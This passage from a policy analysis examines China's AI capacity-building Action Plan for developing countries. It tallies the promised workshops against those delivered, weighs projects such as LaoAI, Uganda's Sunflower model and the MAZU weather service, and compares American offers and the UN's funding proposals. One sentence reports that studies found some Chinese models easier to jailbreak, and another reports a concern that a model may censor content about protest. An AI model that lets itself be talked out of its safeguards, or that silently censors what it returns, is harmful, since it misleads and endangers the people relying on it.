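The fear that China exports its domestic practices predates the Action Plan. By 2020, according to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2020), police in Malaysia had partnered with the Chinese startup Yitu to put facial recognition in body cameras. The Philippines had contracted Huawei and another Chinese company to install more than 10,000 cameras in seven cities, despite vocal domestic opposition. A Chinese digital forensics firm had contracts to train police in nine Southeast Asian countries. Thibaut adds that newer "smart city" projects in the region combine Chinese-built networks with AI surveillance and traffic management.

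None of these is a measure under the Action Plan, and the plan does not mention policing. It does offer to share Chinese practice in regulating AI, and Chatham House notes that when Chinese officials speak of keeping AI under "human control", they effectively mean control by Party bodies such as the Cyberspace Administration of China. A foreign official who hears the phrase in a seminar could therefore understand it differently.

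Basu says that a language model from a Chinese company might censor content on the right to protest wherever someone uses it. A health ministry that uses such a model to sort patient records may never notice, but a newspaper or a school probably would. Open weights offer a partial remedy because users can retrain the model, but this takes skilled people, and the lack of them is the reason for capacity-building. Blablová raises a separate concern about safety, as studies have found some leading Chinese models easier to jailbreak, or talk out of their safeguards, than comparable Western ones. She thinks WAICO could help by encouraging stricter testing.

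Chinese diplomats mostly do not respond to criticism about surveillance. Mierzejewski and Sulima Samujłło list surveillance among the subjects missing from the diplomats' UN speeches. The diplomats do say that China opposes using AI to interfere in other countries' affairs and respects national policies. On that view, a government that buys cameras has made its own choice. CNAS itself says that the buyers wanted stronger state controls, and Basu attributes the spread of online content controls mainly to domestic politics. Both points weaken the claim that China is imposing a model on unwilling governments. They do less to answer concerns about the people being filmed, who had no part in the contract.

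### The American position and the American offer

The United States co-sponsored resolution 78/311 and attended the Group of Friends' first meeting, but its position has changed greatly under President Trump. It declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, and that July it published its own AI Action Plan, which included countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies. In September Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. No other country took this position, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. The next day the United States did not attend the UN's launch of an annual dialogue on AI, whose subjects include capacity gaps in developing countries.

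The American objection is partly about who would benefit from global rules. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, argued that a focus on speculative risks protects established companies and isolates developing countries from the AI economy. He said governance must be local because people's needs differ. The rejection is not quite total, since both the United States and China signed the summit's Delhi Declaration, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*.

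Washington offers American products instead of global governance. The Commerce Department launched the American AI Exports Program in October 2025 to promote packages of hardware, software, models and applications, ExecutiveGov reports. In New Delhi, Kratsios added financing through bodies such as the Export-Import Bank, a volunteer Tech Prosperity Corps to help countries use AI in public services, and a scheme to bring partner countries' companies into the American system. He gave no sums for these, so the complaint that the Chinese plan has no budget applies here too.

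The complaint about dependence applies to American technology too. Kratsios denied seeking to lock customers in and said of infrastructure that American companies build abroad, "They build it; it's yours." At the same summit, by Basu's account, White House adviser Sriram Krishnan said, "We want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack", from chips upward. A country that did so would depend on the United States in much the way that Thibaut warns of depending on China. Tech Policy Press' *Why Trump’s New AI Action Plan Spells Trouble for the Global South* points to the long American record of using control over technology for foreign policy, and warns that "cutting off access can happen in an instant". Customers of closed American models are especially exposed because they hold no copy of the model. Kratsios answered that American open-source models also exist and that customers can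 adapt them locally.

### Taking offers from several suppliers

Many people in the countries concerned do not accept that they must pick a side. According to an April 2026 article in The Diplomat, African governments can "play competing offers off one another" and then write their own rules. The article argues that Africa's digital market is too large for one supplier to corner, and that African states often choose Western norms over Chinese ones. The argument is probably strongest for big markets such as Nigeria and Kenya. Lesotho, with about two million people, may struggle to attract a second bid.

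In *Southeast Asian Digital Sovereignty*, a thesis at Universitas Gadjah Mada in Indonesia, Widyaputri (2026) finds that Southeast Asian dealings with the Digital Silk Road reflect "strategic negotiation" and not "structural dependence". But the thesis is about cross-border online shopping, where changing supplier is easier than with a national data centre. Indonesia's coordinating minister for economic affairs, Airlangga Hartarto, called AI "the next chapter" in cooperation with China, though Lingua Sinica notes that Xinhua quoted him without independent comment on the terms.

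Philippine analysts sound less confident. *Navigating digital transformation and geopolitical rivalry* (Amador, Baladjay and Carrozza, 2025) describes the Philippines as lagging in infrastructure, skills and regulatory readiness, and says the Digital Silk Road has become "deeply embedded" in its telecommunications, data centres and public sector. Officials in the region, including some from governments that were happy to accept Chinese infrastructure, told Carrozza that they distrusted Chinese platforms. The Eco-Business opinion article *For Southeast Asia, the AI race is about access, not supremacy* says the practical test is whether AI stays "affordable, locally relevant, continuously available and politically accessible". A government that relies on either superpower for AI can fail the last two parts of that test.

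It is easier to find what Latin American governments have done than what they have argued. Brazil signed an agreement with China in July 2025 for a joint centre on AI applications, and a year later it became a founding signatory of WAICO. Neither step shows how Brazilian officials weigh the Chinese offer against others.

This kind of bargaining needs at least two willing sellers and a buyer free to deal with both. Hao thinks Southeast Asian countries can gain from the competition but warns that rivalry could push them to choose between systems. There are early signs that countries are taking sides. Pax Silica, an American-led group for securing the AI supply chain, includes Singapore, the Philippines, South Korea, Japan and India, and none of these five is among WAICO's 29 founding signatories. But a country's memberships don't necessarily determine what it buys, and the Philippines still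 has a great deal of Chinese equipment.

Bargaining also takes expertise. Carrozza concludes that the states best able to resist Chinese influence over their rules are those with the most capable institutions, whether or not they are loyal American allies. A ministry with good lawyers and engineers can spot a contract clause that ties it to one cloud provider and insist on changing it. If Chinese training produced such people, it would make their countries harder for anyone, including China, to lock in. A course that taught them only to operate Chinese products would make lock-in easier.

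### The facts on which the views part

Much of the disagreement is about checkable facts. How much of the plan is new depends on what China had already agreed with each partner before 25 September 2024, and on whether later projects brought extra money, people or equipment. The 20 digital projects promised to Africa are an obvious place to start checking.

Who controls what China helps to build depends on the contracts and on who holds the passwords. These determine who owns the data centre, who can read the data, and whether local staff can retrain or replace a model without asking the supplier.

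The hardest question to settle is whether participation changes how states vote or regulate. The General Assembly adopted both of its 2024 AI resolutions without a vote, so there are no voting records to compare. Draft laws and the amendments governments propose in negotiations would be better evidence. Researchers would still need to compare these with each government's earlier positions, because countries such as Belarus and Cuba sided with China at the UN long before it offered AI courses.

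## What has been delivered since 2024

China's only countable pledge was to hold ten workshops and seminars, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. By then, the foreign ministry had held three workshops in its numbered AI capacity-building series, the first of them three weeks before Wang announced the plan. Yicai calls the workshop that opened in September 2026 the fourth, so there is little doubt about the count. The table also includes events by other organisers.

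| Event | Date | Host and place | Length | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First workshop, ministry series | 3–6 September 2024 | China and the UN, Shanghai | 4 days | Nearly 40 |
| Second workshop, ministry series | 12–17 May 2025 | Tsinghua University, Beijing | 6 days | 35 |
| Third workshop, ministry series | From 20 October 2025 | East China Normal University, Shanghai | Not given | 21 |
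| Workshop affiliated with UNIDO, the UN's industrial development agency | Under way on 23 October 2025 | Shanghai | Not given | Not given |
| Practical AI capacity building in the Asia-Pacific | 23 November 2025 | Guangzhou, host not given | 1 day | Not given |
| Workshop for Africa and the Asia-Pacific | Announced for late May 2026 | China and UN DESA, Zhejiang | Not given | Not given |
| AI-driven digital trade | 21 July 2026 | World Internet Conference, Xi'an | Not given | Not given |
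| Fourth workshop, ministry series | 7–12 September 2026 | Peking University, Beijing | 6 days | 37 |

The second workshop is the best documented. China Daily (2025) reported that 37 representatives from 35 developing countries attended. At the opening ceremony, Deputy Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu said that the UN's digital technology office had sent experts to take part and give guidance throughout (Ma, 2025). According to Tsinghua University's *The Second Workshop on AI Capacity Building held*, the ministry hosted the event, the university organised it and Gill addressed it by video.

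China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *The 3rd Workshop on AI Capacity Building Held in Shanghai* (2025) confirms that the third workshop took place. Yao (2026), in the Fudan University report *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends*, puts attendance at 38 people from 21 countries. The participants were government officials, who heard about governance, ethics, industry and education and visited companies and research institutes. This introduction to the subject is useful for someone who has to draft a policy, but it does not train anyone to build or maintain an AI system.

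Whether the other events count depends on what China meant by "the Chinese government", which the plan said would hold the workshops and seminars. The term could cover any ministry and perhaps a public university. Including the World Internet Conference would be a stretch, since China Daily (2026) describes it as an international organisation, and its event came after the deadline. SMU, a university in Singapore, reports that one of its professors spoke in Guangzhou but does not name the organiser. The UNIDO event may not be separate from the third workshop, since Bi (2025), in *AI for all*, places its participants at a Shanghai research institute that same week.

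On the strictest reading, China held two of the ten promised events on time. The total is five if everything in the table is counted, including the workshop that preceded the plan.

Chinese officials have not claimed in their main statements on the plan that they met the target. Neither Mao Ning, the foreign ministry spokesperson who introduced the fourth workshop, nor Guo, who presented the Progress Report a month later, mentioned it. China may well have held other seminars that the press did not cover. If so, it could show whether it met the target by listing their dates and hosts.

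### Projects under the other actions

Yao has compiled the fullest list of projects relevant to the rest of the plan, ranging from cloud services in Saudi Arabia to driverless trucks at an English port. Yao presents them as examples of what China has done since a different document, the Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025, and seldom says who paid for them.

The clearest infrastructure case is in Cambodia, where ByteDC has launched what Yao calls a sovereign cloud, meaning that government departments, regulators and banks can keep their data and computing inside the country. It runs on Huawei Cloud Stack, a version of Huawei's cloud software for use in a customer's own data centre. The project looks like an ordinary commercial sale, since Yao mentions no Chinese aid and does not connect it with the Action Plan.

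A laboratory in Brazil is closer to what the plan offered. Two public institutions, Brazil's National Institute of the Semi-Arid Region and China Agricultural University, set it up to develop machinery and AI for small family farms in the dry regions. It also works on environmental monitoring and data analysis. Yao does not give its budget or start date, or mention any link to the plan. In July 2026, Xinhua gave a different recent example of a joint laboratory, an agreement between two Chinese companies and the University of Ioannina in Greece, which is not in the Global South.

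Among applications, the weather-warning system MAZU, which the China Meteorological Administration developed and provides, has the best figures. By April 2026, according to Yao, the agency had deployed MAZU in seven countries, including Pakistan and the Solomon Islands, and supported users in more than 40 through the cloud. It supplied data products to 153 countries and regions and provided training that covered 89. The data products reach the most places but are the most limited service. They may leave forecasters better informed, but only the seven deployments come close to giving a country its own system.

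Another frequently cited project has a Chinese-owned recipient. State Grid, China's state-owned electricity company, released its own AI model for power networks in December 2024 and extended it to Brazil in 2025 to help inspect transmission lines owned by its Brazilian subsidiary. Brazilians also benefit if the power supply becomes more reliable.

The strongest results on language come from Laos and Uganda. A joint China-Laos AI centre produced LaoAI, a national model trained on Lao text and released in September 2025. Governments are directly involved in the centre, which also plans computing facilities and training. In Uganda, a local team built Sunflower, a model that covers 31 Ugandan languages, by adapting Qwen 3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Sunflower is good evidence for China's argument about open models, but it is weak evidence for the Action Plan because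 the team needed no agreement with China and Yao describes no Chinese role beyond the original model.

Yao reports that Alibaba's open Qwen models had passed a billion downloads by February 2026 and that users had made more than 200,000 derivative models from them. Xinhua put downloads of all Chinese open models above 10 billion by July. Neither figure shows how many downloads came from developing countries, and the example Xinhua gave was Airbnb, an American company that uses Qwen for customer service.

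Governance exchange has mostly produced meetings and agreements on future work. China and the Southeast Asian bloc ASEAN agreed at a ministerial roundtable to promote a joint AI safety network that would test algorithms, warn of model risks, detect deepfakes and coordinate emergency responses. This fits the tenth action well, though an agreement to promote a network does not mean one is operating. Amina Mohammed attended a meeting on AI and human development in Xi'an in August 2026, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's *Coordinator for AI Affairs of the Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2026), so China can still bring senior UN officials to such events.

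Training outside the workshop series may have reached more people than the workshops. Tianjin University of Technology and other Chinese institutions helped Colombia's education ministry train a first group of 125 teachers, many from remote areas, while the second and third workshops together had 75 participants. Huawei has also agreed with Peru's government to train 20,000 young people, but that is a target, and Yao does not say how many have finished a course.

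### The shrimp farms of Takeo

In Cambodia's Takeo province, drones drop feed into shrimp ponds while sensors monitor the water around the clock. Operators receive the readings and quickly adjust conditions. Xinhua's *China's AI solutions power development, improve safety across Global South* (2026) reports that local farmers "have more than tripled their annual income per hectare" with the help of such technologies.

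Feed is a major cost in shrimp farming, uneaten feed fouls the water, and poor water can kill a whole pond. A farmer who feeds more precisely and notices a fall in oxygen within minutes should therefore lose fewer shrimp. Because the benefit is plausible, the report is reasonable evidence that the equipment is in use and that somebody involved considers it a success.

It is much weaker evidence of how far incomes rose, because "income" could mean sales or profit. Suppose, with invented figures, that annual sales per hectare rose from $2,000 to $6,500. Sales have more than tripled, but if extra feed, electricity, young shrimp and equipment cost $3,500 a year, the farmer is only $1,000 a year better off. If a subsidy pays for the drones, the farmer gains more, but the subsidy may end.

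The starting year also matters, because disease can ruin a shrimp harvest and make the next normal year look like a large improvement. Xinhua doesn't give a baseline, the number of farms or the period covered, and it doesn't say how the programme chose the farmers. If the programme picked the most skilled or best financed, their neighbours could buy the same equipment and do worse.

Even if profit really tripled, that would not show how much the AI contributed. Farmers who join a programme like this may also dig better ponds, buy healthier young shrimp or stock them more densely, and any of these can raise income per hectare without AI. Researchers could separate the effects by comparing several seasons of accounts from farms with the full system, farms with only the ordinary improvements, and farms with neither.

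The project's connection to the Action Plan is also uncertain. Xinhua credits a China-ASEAN smart farm pilot programme but does not say who funds it, when it began or who owns the equipment. Farming is among the fields in the plan's second action, so China could fairly cite the ponds as the kind of work it promised. To credit the plan for them, it would have to show that the pilot started or grew because of the plan.

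### The Progress Report and Xi's new promises

China released the Progress Report in October 2026 at the Global Governance Forum in Xiong'an, a new city south of Beijing. Its full text is hard to find, and Guo's summary is the version generally available. According to China News Service, he said the report reviewed two years of results, practical experience and "vivid cases", and called for demand-led cooperation that supplies models, data and skilled people together. He gave no project count, spending total or figure for the ten workshops.

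*Global Governance Forum concludes in Xiong'an New Area* (Hu, 2026), a long Global Times article about the AI discussions there, does not mention the Progress Report. The full report may well contain the missing figures, but Guo's summary includes nothing an outsider can check.

By then China had already made new promises. In July 2026, Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference that China would offer developing countries 5,000 training opportunities over five years, according to China Daily's *Xi calls for equitable AI governance* (2026). The foreign ministry has confirmed this pledge, with Mao repeating the number and the period at a September briefing, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report. Press reports described two further pledges, for AI application centres with six regional blocs and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. The ministry's summary of the conference, in China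 Net's report of a July briefing (2026), says that Xi announced three major measures but does not list them.

All three are promises, though the training pledge is much easier to check than the one made in 2024. It amounts to 1,000 places a year, which would take about 27 workshops of the size held in 2025. China will therefore have to run larger courses, move some online or bring in many more institutions. The quality of a "place" is undefined, and a week of lectures and visits apparently counts as one, since Mao presented the Peking University workshop as a first step in carrying out the pledge.

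China may be partly repackaging older work in two of its new promises. MAZU was already running in seven countries by April 2026. At a forum that Yao's report covers, China and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian bloc that includes Russia and India, had published a plan for an AI application centre, which had a director by October. If that centre is one of the six promised, China still has five to set up.

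### The need as the UN measured it

The UN Secretary-General's 2025 report, *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building*, gives a rough idea of how much capacity-building is needed. It sorts countries into five levels. Countries at level 0 have little computing power, unreliable electricity and connections, scarce data and almost no specialists, while those at level 4 build advanced models themselves. In 2024, 59 percent of UN members and 84 percent of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy.

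For a level 0 country, the Secretary-General recommends a minimum package of some computing power, usable data, basic skills and the ability to adapt existing models, plus a national strategy and international cooperation. Private investors will rarely pay for this because the returns are too low. He therefore proposes a Global Fund on AI, starting with $1 billion to $3 billion, to move a group of countries from level 0 to level 1 within two to four years. Governments and foundations would provide the core funding. He also suggests other sources, including voluntary contributions from technology platforms, set at 0.01 to 0.05 percent of the value of relevant transactions, and cancelling a country's debt if it spends the same amount on AI capacity.

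Governments and other donors had already announced large sums, such as a proposed $60 billion fund for Africa, but much of this was still preliminary, and some announcements came before anyone had identified a source for the money. The Secretary-General warns that even if the African fund covered the whole continent, 48 vulnerable countries in other regions might be left out.

Chinese projects do reach some such countries, including Laos, Cambodia and the Solomon Islands. But much of the investment Yao lists is in places where customers can pay. The only sum Yao gives for cloud and data centre projects is the more than $150 million that Tencent, a Chinese internet company, plans to invest in Saudi Arabia. China has published no total for the Action Plan to compare with the Secretary-General's $1 billion to $3 billion.

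He also wants the fund to publish yearly results, admit independent evaluators and release part of the money only when a country reaches agreed goals. His example of good training is a five-module German course in AI governance, in which officials practise writing procurement guides and tools for assessing algorithms. He reports that more than 87 percent of its participants had implemented national AI strategies within 18 months. This figure probably overstates the course's effect, since a national strategy involves the whole government and might have come about anyway. But the German organisers did follow up with their participants, whereas the published accounts of China's workshops don't cover what participants did after returning home.

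In a July 2025 report, the Secretary-General asked governments to consider setting up centres for exchange and cooperation and linking them to a UN support network. That network opened in Geneva on 5 July 2026 as the Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building. Xinhua's *China attends launch of global AI capacity development network* (2026) names a Fudan University centre, which opened in July 2025, as a founding member.

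According to the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Multiple Major Achievements Released for the First Time!* (2026), the Fudan centre helped design how the network's members work together. At its forum in Shanghai two weeks after the launch, Gill called the network an accelerator for capacity-building. Another participant, the Cambodian researcher Chuor Porchourng, listed among the obstacles too little infrastructure, cultural bias in training data and the difficulty of producing good local material quickly. An African academic network with about 40 member institutions had already trained teachers from 11 countries. Through the UN network, China can contribute inside a body it does not control, and other members can compare Chinese help with what they get elsewhere. The network is only a few months old, and neither account mentions a budget for it.

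### How much is new, and who can run it

Some of the work is new since September 2024, including three workshops, the release of LaoAI and State Grid's system in Brazil, but far less of it can be traced to the Action Plan. China Education News (2026) reports that the National Development and Reform Commission has published a collection of Chinese AI cooperation projects three years in a row. The first edition therefore dates from 2024, and some of its projects were probably under way before the plan.

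China also credits the same work to several plans and pledges. Yao treats the third workshop as progress since the 2025 governance plan, while the fourth counts toward Xi's 2026 training pledge. In Global Times' *China to work with all parties to ensure AI delivers sustainable value* (2026), Mao goes further than Guo or Lin by describing the founding of WAICO as part of carrying out the Action Plan. Each description may be fair by itself, but anyone adding up the results of every Chinese plan would count some events two or three times.

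The projects differ most in whether the recipients could carry on alone. Uganda's team has its own copy of the model and has shown that it can retrain it. Singapore is rich and has plenty of engineers, and its national AI programme rebuilt its Southeast Asian language model on Qwen after earlier using a model from the American company Meta. A customer with those resources can evidently change supplier, and could presumably leave Alibaba the same way. Yao says the new version runs on consumer-grade devices, which removes one reason to depend on somebody else's data centre.

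Cambodia's cloud keeps data in the country, but ByteDC will presumably need Huawei for software updates and serious repairs. The more than 40 countries that use MAZU through the cloud depend on China to keep the service running, and it is unclear whether the seven with deployments have people who can maintain them. Yao does not say whether Lao engineers hold LaoAI's model files and can retrain the model without the joint centre, which would make Laos less dependent on outside help.

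China's stated goal of independent development implies the same test, and Liu Bin, an assistant foreign minister, repeated that goal at the fourth workshop. Yao argues that cooperation should go beyond equipment purchases, platform access and short-term training, and concedes that some projects have not yet been shown to work in continued operation. A Lao or Cambodian ministry could run the test by asking its own staff to retrain a model or restore a failed server without help from the supplier's engineers.
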